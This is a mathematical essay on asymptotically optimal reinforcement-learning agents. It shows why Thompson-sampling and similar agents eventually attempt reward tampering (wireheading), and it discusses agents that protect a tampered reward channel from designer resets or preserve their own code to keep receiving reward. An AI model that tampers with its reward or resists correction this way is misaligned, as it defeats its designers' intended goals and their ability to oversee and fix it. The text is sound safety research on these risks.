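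Over many tries, what matters is the average of the logarithm of this factor, which is about 2.28. The number of tries up to step $T$ is therefore about $(\ln T)/2.28$, or close to one for each extra digit in $T$. That means about 6 tries in the first million steps and 12 in the first trillion. A failed try costs three rewards of 0.5, so the agent gives up only about 18 units of reward in a trillion steps. If the path does open at some step $k$, the agent finds out at its first try after $k$, usually within a few times $k$ steps. (In the actual algorithm the blocks slowly lengthen, which makes the tries somewhat rarer but doesn't end them.)

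The Bayes-optimal agent with the same prior gives up almost at once. A successful try is worth 0.81 and a failed one $0.9^3\times0.5$, or about 0.36, so trying is better than staying only if the chance of success is above about 0.30. After a failure at step $s$ that chance is at most $1/(s+2)$, so a failure at step 2 or later keeps the agent at home for good. The Thompson agent doesn't consider how much a failure would lose. It tries the path with probability equal to the weight of the hypotheses under which trying is best.

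The tries also rule out strong optimality. After the agent's first step down the locked path, turning back would give it one reward of 0 and then 0.5 for ever, which is worth 0.45. But the agent is committed to its draw, so it takes the second step, and its value is at most 0.405, a shortfall of at least 0.045. With probability 1 this happens infinitely often, so the shortfall doesn't converge to zero along the agent's history. The expected shortfall does converge to zero, because the chance of being in the middle of a try at step $t$ falls roughly like $1/t$.

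The strongly optimal agent Inq, from the 2019 paper by Cohen and colleagues, avoids this problem by not committing to explorations in advance. It decides at random at each step whether to continue, so it must choose to continue $m$ times to complete an exploration of $m$ steps. An agent that continued along the locked path with probability 0.01 after the first step would have a shortfall there of only about 0.00045. The drawback is that Inq completes far fewer of the explorations it begins. Cohen and colleagues accept this because the value of an agent that locked itself into long explorations would "plummet infinitely often".

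### How long is "eventually"?

If the agent draws a hypothesis with probability $p$ each time, it takes $1/p$ draws on average to pick it. For AIXI and similar agents, $p$ depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that computes the hypothesis. In the simplest version, each extra bit halves the prior probability. Inq's prior falls slightly faster, so that its total uncertainty is finite. A hypothesis that matches the truth until the agent performs some act needs a longer program than the truth, because the program must also describe the act and its result.

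The table shows the average wait for a hypothesis that matches the truth until the agent takes an action it has not tried. We assume that the truth has nearly all the weight, that $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon_t=1/t$, and that the agent takes one step per second.

| Extra bits in the program | Average wait in draws | Steps, approximately | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 100,000 | 28 hours |
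| 20 | 1.05 million | 180 million | 6 years |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 340 trillion | 11 million years |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10²⁰ | 16 trillion years |

One could object that if "eventually" means 11 million years, no real agent will ever reach the forced test, so the theorem has no practical relevance. The objection is stronger when the horizon grows. Under weights $1/t^2$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, each block lasts 99 times as long as everything before it, so the agent's age grows a hundredfold between draws, and a million draws take about $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$ steps.

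The objection holds for long, specific plans but is much weaker for simple acts. A sequence of 60 arbitrary choices between two actions generally takes about 60 bits to describe, so no physical agent will reach it by sampling hypotheses. "Always press the left button" has a short description however many presses it involves, and the agent tests short descriptions first. Many hypotheses can also favour the same act, differing only in how much reward it brings or how soon. The wait for the act depends on their total weight. If one hypothesis with 20 extra bits takes about a million draws to come up, a thousand such hypotheses reduce the wait to about a thousand draws.

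The agent may also act on the hypothesis long before the average wait is over. If $p$ is one in a million, the agent has about a 1% chance of acting on the hypothesis within its first 10,000 draws. If a million copies of the agent ran independently, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them would act on the hypothesis in its first draw.

The theorem also doesn't fix the number of extra bits, because program length depends on the programming language. If a language can describe an act and its result in 20 fewer bits, the wait for that act is about a million times shorter. Whether the agent runs a particular test within a real lifetime therefore depends on the prior, which the designer chooses.

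The benefits of the optimality guarantee take as long to arrive as the test does. Suppose the act really does lead to better rewards, and the true hypothesis is 40 bits longer than a simpler one that fits everything the agent has seen. The agent then takes about a trillion draws to find the better policy. An agent that doesn't live long enough to make the test never learns what it would have revealed.

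## What happens when a hypothesis says that tampering with reward pays?

A Thompson agent eventually tries any action that stays available and is part of the best plan under a hypothesis that the evidence has not ruled out. That action may be tampering, which means interfering with the channel that delivers rewards or observations so that the reward the agent receives no longer measures what the designers intended.

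### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), model tampering with an imaginary device called the delusion box. It sits between the agent and the rest of the world, which they call the inner environment. One part of each action goes to the inner environment, which returns a percept. The other part is a program for the box, which converts that percept into the one the agent receives. At first the program leaves percepts unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that sets every reward to 1. The inner environment can't read the program, so it can't react to the change.

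Ring and Orseau consider four kinds of agent, all of which plan in the same way but maximise different things:

- The reinforcement-learning agent maximises its reward.
- The goal-seeking agent wants its observations to meet some goal, and each step of delay halves what this is worth.
- The prediction-seeking agent maximises the number of percepts it predicts correctly.
- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many of its hypotheses as possible.

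They argue that the first three will use the box. The reinforcement-learning agent sets its reward to 1 and can leave its other observations unchanged, so it still sees the world. The goal-seeking agent feeds itself the shortest series of observations that meets its goal. If one observation is enough and reaching the goal without the box takes ten steps, the box is worth using once its probability exceeds 1/512. The prediction-seeking agent makes the box produce something easy to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because an observation it has written itself gives it no information about the inner environment.

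The argument about the reinforcement-learning agent is short. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box existing, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least $P\times 1$. Not using it is worth at most $\bar r$ if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, which makes $P\bar r+(1-P)$. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

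For $\bar r=0.7$ this is about 0.77.

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. Their algebra is correct, but they don't explain how $P$ gets so high. They assume in a footnote that the agent has already explored and that $P$ is as high as the argument needs. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, restates the argument, notes that it isn't a complete proof, and adds that an agent can raise $P$ arbitrarily close to 1 by exploring.

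It can, but a Bayes-optimal agent may stop exploring for good, as Orseau's result shows, and $P$ may then stay low. Thompson sampling avoids this problem because it tests the box even while $P$ is low.

### Intended and received reward

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe tampering with a function. ("Wireheading" is another word for tampering with one's own reward. It comes from experiments in which rats neglected food to stimulate the pleasure centre of their brain through a wire.) Let $\check r$ be the reward that the designers' judge gives to the state $s$ of the world, and $r$ the reward that reaches the agent. Then

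$$r=d_s(\check r),$$

where $d_s$ is the self-delusion function of that state. In normal operation $d_s$ is the identity, so the agent receives what the judge gave. Suppose a chess referee gives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the agent rewires its sensor so that it always reads 1. Now $d_s$ maps every reward to 1, and the agent receives 1 for losing.

The agent's hypotheses are only about percepts, which contain $r$ but not $d_s$ or $\check r$. The posterior, the value and the optimal policy are therefore the same whether a reward of 1 comes from a won game or a rewired sensor.

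The agent can't tell the difference from its percepts either, unless it knows something more about how they arise. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove this for MDPs in which the observed reward may differ from the true one. For any true reward function and any way of corrupting it, replacing each true reward $x$ by $1-x$ and adjusting the corruption to compensate leaves the observed rewards unchanged. An observed 0.7, for example, may be a true 0.7 or a true 0.3 that the channel turned into 0.7. So if every kind of corruption is possible, any agent's worst-case regret, measured in true reward, is at least half that of the worst possible agent. Their example is a household robot that gets full reward in the shower, where water short-circuits its sensor. The robot can't rule out that the shower reward is correct and the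 reward for baking cakes is the error.

Tampering is therefore a label that the designers apply. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward program initially gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the program. Two other squares represent the program's memory, and stepping on one flips the sign of the reward for rocks or diamonds. The optimal policy is to make both rewards positive and then collect everything. The designers would call this tampering, but if someone published the same grid as a puzzle in which certain squares make diamonds valuable, the same moves would be the intended solution. As the paper notes, we can't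 identify tampering from a standard MDP alone. We also need to know which part of the world serves as the reward program and what the designers assumed the agent would leave alone.

An agent can tamper with the reward program itself or with the program's input, for example by taping a picture of diamonds to the camera. Both are ways to change future percepts, but if the agent and the reward program use the same camera, the picture also hides things the agent may need to know.

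### Building a tampering hypothesis

Let $\mu$ be the true environment and let $A$ be an act that the designers would call tampering, such as writing to the memory cell that holds the reward. The tampering hypothesis $\nu$ copies $\mu$ until the agent performs $A$, and from then on gives a reward of 1 at every step:

$$\nu(r_t=1\mid h_{<t}a_t)=1\quad\text{once the agent has performed } A.$$

The observations can continue as they would in $\mu$. The class of all computable environments contains such a hypothesis if a program can recognise $A$.

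If the tampering fails and the reward is below 1, the history has probability zero under $\nu$, so Bayes' rule removes $\nu$ immediately. But the agent still follows the $\nu$-optimal policy until its block ends. If $\nu$ still gave a reward of 1 for every action, every action would be optimal under $\nu$, and the agent could do anything for the rest of the block. Defining $\nu$ to copy $\mu$ again after a failure prevents this, so the agent returns to work after one bad step.

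### An example with numbers

Suppose honest work gives a reward of 0.7 at every step, and the discount factor is 0.9. The tampering hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.01. The alternative, with probability 0.99, is that an attempt to tamper gives a reward of 0 for one step and changes nothing else. Both hypotheses make the same predictions about honest work, so their probabilities stay the same until the agent tries to tamper.

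For a Bayes-optimal agent that gives the tampering hypothesis probability $p$, one test is worth

$$p\times 1+(1-p)\times0.9\times0.7=0.63+0.37\,p.$$

The test is worth more than 0.7 only if $p$ is above about 0.19. With $p=0.01$ it is worth about 0.634, so the agent keeps working. Nothing the agent sees while working can change $p$, so it never runs the test.

A Thompson agent draws the tampering hypothesis with probability 0.01 each time, and the optimal policy under that hypothesis is to tamper at once. The first attempt therefore takes 100 draws on average, and has a 99% chance of coming within 459. With $\varepsilon_t=1/t$, the 100th draw happens at around step 7,400, or after about two hours at one step per second.

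The threshold of 0.19 is much lower than the 0.77 from Ring and Orseau's formula. Their bound assumes that a world without a box could offer an honest reward of 1, and it doesn't consider an agent that tries the box once and goes back to work. In general, if a failed test costs one step at reward 0, the Bayes-optimal agent tests when

$$p>\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\bar r}{1-\gamma\bar r}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ the threshold is about 0.023, but with $\gamma=0.999$ it is about 0.0023, so a Bayes-optimal agent with $p=0.01$ and the larger $\gamma$ would test immediately. With discount weights $1/t^2$, the horizon grows over time, and the agent tests from about step 230 on. In the example, the agent holds back because a failed test loses reward, not because it respects the reward channel.

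The penalty for a failed attempt doesn't affect how often the Thompson agent draws the tampering hypothesis. If failure meant ten steps at reward 0, the Bayes-optimal agent would need $p$ above about 0.60 to tamper, and if it meant reward 0 forever, it would need $p$ above 0.7. The Thompson agent's first attempt would still come after 100 draws on average, because the penalty doesn't exist under the hypothesis it follows when it tampers.

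### Three outcomes

What happens next depends on the true environment. Suppose the agent first tries tampering at step 7,400. The table shows averages over the first million steps. It assumes that there is only one tampering hypothesis and that the agent stops doing its job if tampering succeeds.

| What the act really does | Average received reward | Average intended reward | Shortfall at the end |
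|---|---|---|---|
| Gives reward 1 for ever | 0.998 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Gives 0 for one step, changes nothing else | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 |
| Gives reward 0 for ever | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |

The guarantee requires the shortfall to vanish, and it does in all three cases.

If tampering works, $\nu$ is the true environment and tampering is the optimal policy. An agent that never tampers has a shortfall of 0.3 at every step. The probability that the Thompson agent hasn't yet tampered after $n$ draws is $0.99^n$, so its expected shortfall is about $0.3\times0.99^n$, which is 0.11 after 100 draws and 0.002 after 500. The convergence theorem holds here only because the agent tampers.

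The theorem defines value only in terms of received reward, but the designers may care about something quite different. In the first row of the table, the agent's average received reward is nearly perfect, while its intended reward is almost the same as if it had destroyed itself.

If one act permanently sets the reward to 1, every policy is optimal afterwards, including honest work, so the theory doesn't determine what the agent does next. But if the reward stays at 1 only while the agent holds down a key, releasing the key for good would lower its reward by 0.3 per step. The agent therefore has to spend nearly all its time holding the key for its shortfall to vanish.

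Designers may also notice and respond. If they repair the channel after a while and the agent goes back to earning 0.7 per step by working, tampering still gives it more reward overall, and it tampers again whenever it can. If they instead set the reward to 0 for ever after $k$ steps, tampering is worth $1-0.9^k$. This exceeds 0.7 when $k$ is at least 12, so with this discount factor, permanent punishment makes tampering worse than working only if it comes within 11 steps.

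The possibility of a response also gives the agent a reason to protect the altered channel. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that tampering is a uniquely rational solution for an agent that takes maximising reward seriously. It adds that the mere prospect of tampering later would encourage such an agent to preserve itself and to deceive people. "Uniquely" is too strong for the agents described here, since some of them already get a reward of 1 honestly and others would face punishment too soon. The point about protection does carry over, and its strength depends on discounting. Suppose there is a risk $q$ at each step that someone resets the reward to 0 for ever, and the agent can remove this risk by giving up one step of reward. This is worthwhile if

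$$q>\Big(\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\Big)^2,$$

taking the protective step itself to be free of risk. For $\gamma=0.9$, the risk has to be above about 1.2% per step. For $\gamma=0.99$, about 0.01% is enough.

**Tampering fails harmlessly.** The agent receives a 0, which refutes $\nu$. If the class contains no other tampering hypothesis, the agent does not tamper again and loses only 0.7 of a unit of reward in total.

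A rich class of hypotheses includes variants in which tampering works only from a later date, only if the agent does it twice, or only with a different code. Leike and colleagues' hypotheses about a path that opens at step $k$ have the same form, and they lead to the same pattern of ever rarer attempts. Even a clear explanation of the failure doesn't end the attempts. Suppose the agent sees a message that the memory cell is write-protected. Under one hypothesis, the same message appears now, but the protection lapses at step 1,000,000. The message fits this hypothesis and the true one equally well, so seeing it doesn't change the odds between them.

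**Tampering fails irreversibly.** The attempt might burn out the reward sensor so that it always reads 0, or the designers might switch the agent off. The agent is then in a trap and its shortfall is 0, so Cohen and colleagues describe it as acting optimally.

Suppose that the remaining 0.99 of the prior now belongs to the hypothesis that tampering leads to reward 0 for ever, and that this hypothesis is true. The agent is 99% sure that tampering would ruin it, yet it has a 99% chance of tampering within 459 draws. Before it tampers, its shortfall at each draw is only about 0.007, because it would probably draw the true hypothesis and keep working. The expected shortfall after $n$ draws is therefore about $0.007\times0.99^n$. This goes to zero because the agent is increasingly likely to be in the trap already, where its shortfall is zero. Regret, however, grows by 0.7 per step once the agent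 is trapped.

Leike and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore all the traps, since any of them "might contain hidden treasure". A tampering hypothesis is one example, where the treasure is a reward of 1 and the trap may be a dead sensor.

### Trying to tamper and continuing to tamper

That the agent must try tampering and that it will keep tampering are separate claims, and they need different assumptions.

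The agent must try tampering under the same conditions that force any other test: one of its hypotheses makes tampering strictly better than honest work, honest work doesn't rule that hypothesis out, and the agent keeps getting chances to complete an attempt. Tampering doesn't have to be possible in reality. Even if the reward channel is perfectly sealed, the agent will still try to open it if it can act on the seal and has such a hypothesis.

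The claim that the agent will keep tampering assumes that tampering really does bring more received reward than honest work over the effective horizon, taking into account whatever the designers do in response. It also assumes that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses, because otherwise the convergence theorem doesn't apply. Ring and Orseau make a similar claim about their reinforcement-learning agent, arguing that it uses the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. In a small computer model, Everitt and Hutter's reward-maximising agent also chose the most rewarding delusion every time, but it could predict the result in advance and didn't need to explore.

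Neither claim implies the other. An agent may try tampering many times in a world where it never works. An agent that starts out 99% sure, correctly, that tampering works will probably tamper at its first draw, so the argument about forced tests isn't needed to explain its behaviour.

The theorem doesn't establish how often tampering would work in practice, which is an empirical question. In at least one real case, ordinary actions can change the memory that stores a score. Everitt and colleagues (2021) mention a bug in some versions of a Super Mario game that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves. A capable agent could use the bug to set its score directly. The true environment then contains a plan that yields much more reward than playing well, and an agent with an asymptotic guarantee has to find that plan if it stays available.

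### Tampering with the agent itself

All of this assumes that tampering changes only what the agent receives. The model covers cutting a cable, altering the reward program or misleading the supervisor, because these affect the agent only through later percepts. Rewriting the agent's own code or memory falls outside the model, since nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite the agent's policy. Wyeth and Hutter compare the standard agent to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but isn't part of the game.

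A real agent might edit its record of past rewards, its posterior probabilities or the code that draws hypotheses. It would then no longer be following the Thompson policy $\pi_T$, so the theorem would not apply to it. This could also happen while the agent is tampering with the reward program, because if the two run on the same computer, a write to the wrong part of memory may change both.

In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau go beyond this boundary by letting the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, which an infinitely fast outside device then runs. To get a clear result, they consider a special case in which the code can only be the original or a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and makes the box return 0. With its original code, an optimal reward-maximising agent sets the box to give 1 at every step. It therefore receives 1 exactly when its code is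 intact, so it maximises reward by preserving its code. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent behaves like one whose only aim is to survive. They expect a learning agent to do the same, but again they argue for this rather than prove it.

They also show why survival and thorough exploration conflict. Suppose one action may delete the agent's code for one step. In some environments, an agent that only wants to survive will permanently stop trying that action, even if it later becomes harmless. They reuse Orseau's proof that AIXI can stop exploring, so their result concerns Bayes-optimal planning and doesn't cover Thompson agents with rewritable code.

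In a more radical model, Orseau and Ring treat the agent as just bits in the memory of the machine that computes the universe. The model covers every kind of self-modification, but it assumes so little that Wyeth and Hutter doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence.

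## Would another agent with the same guarantee do the same?

Thompson sampling tries tampering because it acts on hypotheses it draws at random. Using an agent that explores in some other way mostly doesn't avoid this, as Cohen and colleagues show in the same 2020 paper in which a Bayes-optimal agent gives up exploring after one late failure. They derive the attempt to tamper from the optimality guarantee itself, without looking at how the agent chooses its actions.

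### The Try Everything lemma

The lemma is about plans and the contexts in which an agent could start them. A plan is any computable deterministic policy, followed for $m$ steps. A context is a set of histories, such as all histories that end with the agent at a certain keyboard. A context is decidable if a program can always determine whether a given history belongs to it.

The lemma has two versions, both for the class of all computable environments:

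- Strong: if a decidable context occurs infinitely often, a strongly optimal agent carries out every plan from that context infinitely often, with probability 1.
- Weak: a weakly optimal agent does the same if the context occurs regularly, meaning that its share of all steps stays above some positive number in the long run.

Both versions need what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption, that the agent's value in the true environment $\mu$ doesn't keep coming arbitrarily close to 1. The agent may still receive a reward of 1 infinitely often. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that repeatedly receives nine rewards of 1 and then a 0 never has a value above about 0.94.

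The proof of the strong version uses an environment $\nu_n$ that copies $\mu$ until the agent has completed the plan $n$ times from the given context. From the last step of the $n$th run on, it gives a reward of 1 at every step. A program can follow $\mu$, recognise the context and count the runs, so $\nu_n$ is computable and belongs to the class. (Lattimore and Hutter had already used a copy of this kind against deterministic policies, in the example with "up" and "down".)

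Suppose that, with positive probability, the agent is infinitely often one step away from completing its $n$th run. It must then refuse the last step every time, because taking it once would complete the run, and the agent could never be one step away from completing it again. On these histories $\nu_n$ and $\mu$ always behave identically, but in $\nu_n$ the refused step is worth 1.

The agent's value in $\nu_n$ is at most its value in $\mu$ plus the probability that it will still complete the $n$th run. By Lévy's zero–one law, the probability of an event, given the history so far, converges to 1 if the event happens and to 0 if it doesn't. The agent never completes the run, so the probability that it will tends to zero. The published proof skips this step and treats the two environments as equally probable on all histories. The No Heaven assumption keeps the agent's value in $\mu$ below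 1 by some margin, so its shortfall in $\nu_n$ exceeds some positive number infinitely often. A strongly optimal agent can't have such a shortfall in a computable environment.

The agent is therefore one step away from completing its $n$th run only finitely often, for every $n$ and every length of plan. Induction on the length then shows that it completes plans of every length infinitely often. If the agent had carried out a one-step plan only $n-1$ times, each of the infinitely many later occurrences of the context would put it one step from the $n$th run, which is impossible. So it carries out one-step plans infinitely often. If it completed the first $m-1$ steps of an $m$-step plan infinitely often but the whole plan only $n-1$ times, it would again be one step from the $n$th run infinitely often, which is impossible.

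Suppose an agent has typed a three-command tampering sequence four times, and each time the reward dropped to 0 for a while. This history is consistent with an environment in which the fifth attempt works for ever. An agent that stops after four failures would do badly in that environment, so it isn't strongly optimal, and for the same reason neither is an agent that stops after four million.

### When there is a heaven

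If tampering gives a reward of 1 forever, the No Heaven assumption may fail. That wouldn't help the designers, because if honest work yields less reward, the agent must tamper to be optimal.

An agent could also get a reward of 1 at every step without tampering. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent that recognised this could stop exploring, which would amount to freezing its policy. They add that the known asymptotically optimal agents keep trying everything anyway.

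This is surprising for Thompson sampling, because an agent that always receives 1 has nothing to gain from a new act. But it may have something to lose by not trying it. Suppose that under some hypothesis the act does not reduce the reward, and every step $k$ without it carries a risk of $2^{-k}$ that the reward falls to 0 for ever. If the agent never does the act, the probability under this hypothesis that the reward never falls is 0.29. A long run of 1s therefore lowers the odds of the hypothesis against the truth by a factor of at most about 3.5. The agent keeps drawing the hypothesis, and the only optimal policy under it includes the act.

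### Every event happens or moves out of reach

An agent that tries everything will eventually do things with irreversible results. To state this precisely, Cohen and colleagues call an event accessible infinitely often if, for some computable plan of fixed length, some decidable context that keeps occurring, and some fixed probability $\varepsilon>0$, the plan causes the event with probability at least $\varepsilon$ whenever the agent carries it out from that context.

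The first theorem is that under the No Heaven assumption, a strongly optimal agent makes every event either happen or become inaccessible, with probability 1. Given the lemma, the proof takes one line. The agent carries out the plan infinitely often, and the probability that $N$ separate runs all fail to cause the event is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which goes to zero. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, this bound falls below 1% after 4,603 runs. The second theorem is the counterpart for weakly optimal agents, with a context that occurs regularly.

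The paper's title refers to the agent's destruction. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave the definition open. Destruction could mean that all later rewards are 0, that the agent's actions no longer affect what it perceives, or that a person reading the history would say the agent had been destroyed. If destruction becomes inaccessible, they call the agent incapacitated. They don't intend the term for a chess program, but a machine acting in the real world that had no way to damage itself would have lost most of its abilities. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than sublinear regret, but an agent that meets it will still end up destroyed or incapacitated.

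Designers can hope for the theorem's second alternative, that tampering becomes inaccessible. This is hard to achieve with a fixed barrier. If a seal has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking on each attempt, tampering remains accessible, and the chance that the seal breaks within a million attempts is 63%. If the designers strengthen the seal after every attempt, so that the chance of success starts at 1% and halves each time, the chance that any of infinitely many attempts succeeds is below 2%.

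The theorem doesn't establish which event comes first. Suppose the agent carries out two plans equally often, one that succeeds in tampering with probability 0.001 and one that destroys the agent with probability 0.01. Tampering then comes first with probability only about 1/11, and in the other cases destruction makes tampering inaccessible.

### Does the lemma cover Thompson sampling?

Neither version applies directly to Thompson sampling. It isn't strongly optimal, and Leike and colleagues proved only the in-mean form of optimality, though Cohen and colleagues describe it as weakly optimal. The lemma's technique also works for the in-mean form, with a short extra argument that isn't in the paper.

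Let $t_1<t_2<\dots$ be the resampling steps, along which the expected shortfall is known to go to zero. Suppose that in $\mu$, with some probability $p>0$, the agent completes the plan exactly $n-1$ times and then never again, even though the context occurs in at least a fraction $f$ of the draws in the long run. Let $g$ be a lower bound on how much more the plan is worth in $\nu_n$, from the start of the context, than the agent's own policy is worth in $\mu$.

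On these histories $\nu_n$ never differs from $\mu$, so they have the same probability $p$ in $\nu_n$. By Lévy's law, the agent's value in $\nu_n$ approaches its value in $\mu$. Its shortfall in $\nu_n$ is then at least about $g$ at every late draw in the context, and its average over the draws is at least about $fg$. Shortfalls are never negative, so the other histories can't cancel this, and Fatou's lemma gives

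$$\liminf_{N\to\infty}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{\nu_n}^{\pi}\big[\Delta_{t_i}\big]\;\ge\;p\,f\,g\;>\;0.$$

But if the expected shortfall at the draws tends to zero, so does its average. The supposition is therefore false, and the agent carries out the plan infinitely often with probability 1.

For example, suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.7 without tampering and has a 10% chance of permanently giving up a one-step tampering act after five failures. Suppose also that the act is available at half of the agent's draws. In the environment where a sixth attempt would give a reward of 1 for ever, the agent's average expected shortfall stays at or above $0.1\times0.5\times0.3=0.015$. This calculation doesn't depend on Thompson sampling, so every agent with the in-mean guarantee at these steps has to keep trying the act.

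The condition $g>0$ limits which plans the argument covers. A plan of $m$ steps that brings no reward until the last step is worth $0.9^{m-1}$ in $\nu_n$, which exceeds 0.7 only for $m$ up to 4. If the agent continues to earn its usual 0.7 during the plan, the condition holds for any length. For example, a 50-step plan is worth about 0.0017 more than honest work.

The published proof of the weak version doesn't have this condition, but it has a gap. It shows that the agent isn't regularly one step short of completing a plan, then concludes that this happens only finitely often. But the agent might be in that position infinitely often, though ever more rarely, and weak optimality allows errors at such steps. As written, the proof covers only one-step plans. Comparing values at the start of the plan, as above, repairs the proof for the longer plans that are worth starting.

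A strongly optimal agent has to finish even a plan of a hundred unrewarded steps, because for each step there is a computable environment in which taking it is worth 1.

### Reward seekers and information seekers

The lemma shows that the test is unavoidable, but not when or why the agent makes it. Thompson sampling tests an act because some hypothesis predicts reward for it, while two other agents seek information instead.

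BayesExp, which Lattimore introduced and Leike revised, normally follows the Bayes-optimal policy. Whenever it expects to learn more than a certain threshold by exploring, it spends a whole effective horizon on the policy that is most informative. The measure is information gain, which is how far the posterior moves on average. If the outcome of a test settles whether a hypothesis with weight $p$ is true, the expected gain in bits is

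$$p\log_2\frac1p+(1-p)\log_2\frac1{1-p}.$$

This is 1 bit for even odds and about 0.081 bits for $p=0.01$.

BayesExp's threshold $\varepsilon_t$ falls over time, but it must not fall too fast. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives the condition for weak optimality that $H_t(\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$ grows more slowly than $t$. This condition limits the time spent exploring. Under a prior with finite entropy, the agent can gain only a finite amount of information, say 20 bits. If each exploration gains at least $\varepsilon_t$ on average, there can be about $20/\varepsilon_t$ of them, each lasting $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon_t=1/\sqrt t$, exploration takes at most 2.6 billion of the first trillion steps, or 0.26%.

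Inq, the strongly optimal agent from the 2019 paper by Cohen and colleagues, decides at each step whether to explore. It considers "expeditions" of every length $m$, and follows the most informative one with probability

$$\min\Big\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\;\eta\times\text{expected information gain}\Big\},$$

where $\eta$ is a constant that the designer chooses. The first term is 1/2 for one-step expeditions, 1/36 for three steps and 1/1,100 for ten.

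To compare the three agents, suppose again that honest work gives a reward of 0.7 and that a one-step tampering act either gives 1 forever or gives 0 once and changes nothing. The agents are uncertain only about which of these outcomes tampering has. Let $\gamma=0.9$, with $\varepsilon_t=1/t$ for Thompson sampling, $\varepsilon_t=1/\sqrt t$ for BayesExp and $\eta=1$ for Inq. The table gives the approximate step at which each agent first tries tampering, or the average step if the timing is random.

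| Agent | Tampering hypothesis has weight 0.01 | Weight one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 7,400 | 170 million |
| BayesExp | 154 | 2.2 billion |
| Inq | 12 at most | 47,000 at most |

BayesExp runs the test as soon as its threshold falls below the expected gain, so it takes longer to test a very improbable hypothesis than a moderately improbable one. Inq doesn't wait for a threshold, and it tests simple acts soonest.

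The comparison with Inq reverses for long plans, because Inq has to choose to continue at every step. The expedition alone guarantees Inq at most a one in 46,656 chance of completing a three-step plan from any given start, and at most one in $2.6\times10^{30}$ for a ten-step plan. Other expeditions that recommend the same steps improve these odds. Thompson sampling commits to a ten-step plan in a single draw, with probability equal to the weight of the hypothesis that favours it.

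The table also leaves out the other questions an agent could investigate. In a rich class, an information seeker may be less certain about thousands of other things than about tampering, and it investigates those first, including ones irrelevant to reward. Thompson sampling ignores questions that are irrelevant to reward, as it did with button d.

The same difference makes information seekers harder to keep away from the reward channel. If a designer could remove every hypothesis under which tampering pays off, Thompson sampling would have no reason to test it. BayesExp and Inq would still test it as long as their hypotheses made different predictions about what they would observe afterwards, even if every hypothesis predicted low reward. Leike and colleagues write that BayesExp explores its environment class completely, so it learns to predict the results of policies it never adopts, whereas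 Thompson sampling explores in a more "reward-oriented" way.

### Optimistic agents

*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) studies a simpler rule. The agent picks the hypothesis that predicts the highest value among those that fit its history. It follows the optimal policy for that hypothesis until the evidence contradicts it, then picks again. If the hypotheses are deterministic, the agent doesn't use probabilities to choose between them. A hypothesis that predicts a reward of 1 for ever after a single act of tampering ranks first or nearly first, however far-fetched it is.

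For a finite class of deterministic environments, the agent eventually acts optimally at every step, and its number of errors is bounded. With 100 hypotheses and $\gamma=0.9$, it falls short of the optimal value by more than 1% of the highest possible value on at most about 4,600 steps. Sunehag and Hutter extend the optimality result to finite and compact classes of stochastic environments, where it holds with high probability.

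Whether an optimistic agent keeps tampering depends on how many of the lemma's environments $\nu_1,\nu_2,\nu_3,\dots$ are in its class. If it had all of them as hypotheses, there would always be one in which the next attempt led to a reward of 1 for ever, so the agent would do nothing but tamper. With only the first five, it stops tampering after five failed attempts and returns to its ordinary task. The Try Everything lemma doesn't apply to an agent with only these five, because the agent's guarantee doesn't cover the environment in which the sixth attempt succeeds.

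### Is asymptotic optimality worth wanting?

Lattimore and Hutter had already suggested one possible response to their own negative results, which was to accept that even weak optimality is too strong and look for something weaker but still useful. Cohen and colleagues give a more personal reason for doing so. As a child, one of them wondered whether he would be able to fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump, but he thought it unlikely that he would fly and never tried, although it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity all the time.

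People disagree about what to aim for instead. In the forum discussion *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, Wei Dai pointed out that the paper describes it as reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring. He asked why the paper then calls for more theory about "parenting" artificial agents rather than recommending Bayes-optimality. Michael Cohen replied that the simplest form of parenting is built around a Bayes-optimal agent. Such an agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but it isn't guaranteed to strike the right balance. How much it explores depends on its prior. A trusted supervisor might lead it to places where the trade-off is less severe.

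The tampering example supports Cohen here, because a larger discount factor alone made the Bayes-optimal agent tamper at once. Unlike an asymptotically optimal agent, a Bayes-optimal agent isn't certain to test tampering, but it isn't guaranteed to avoid it either.

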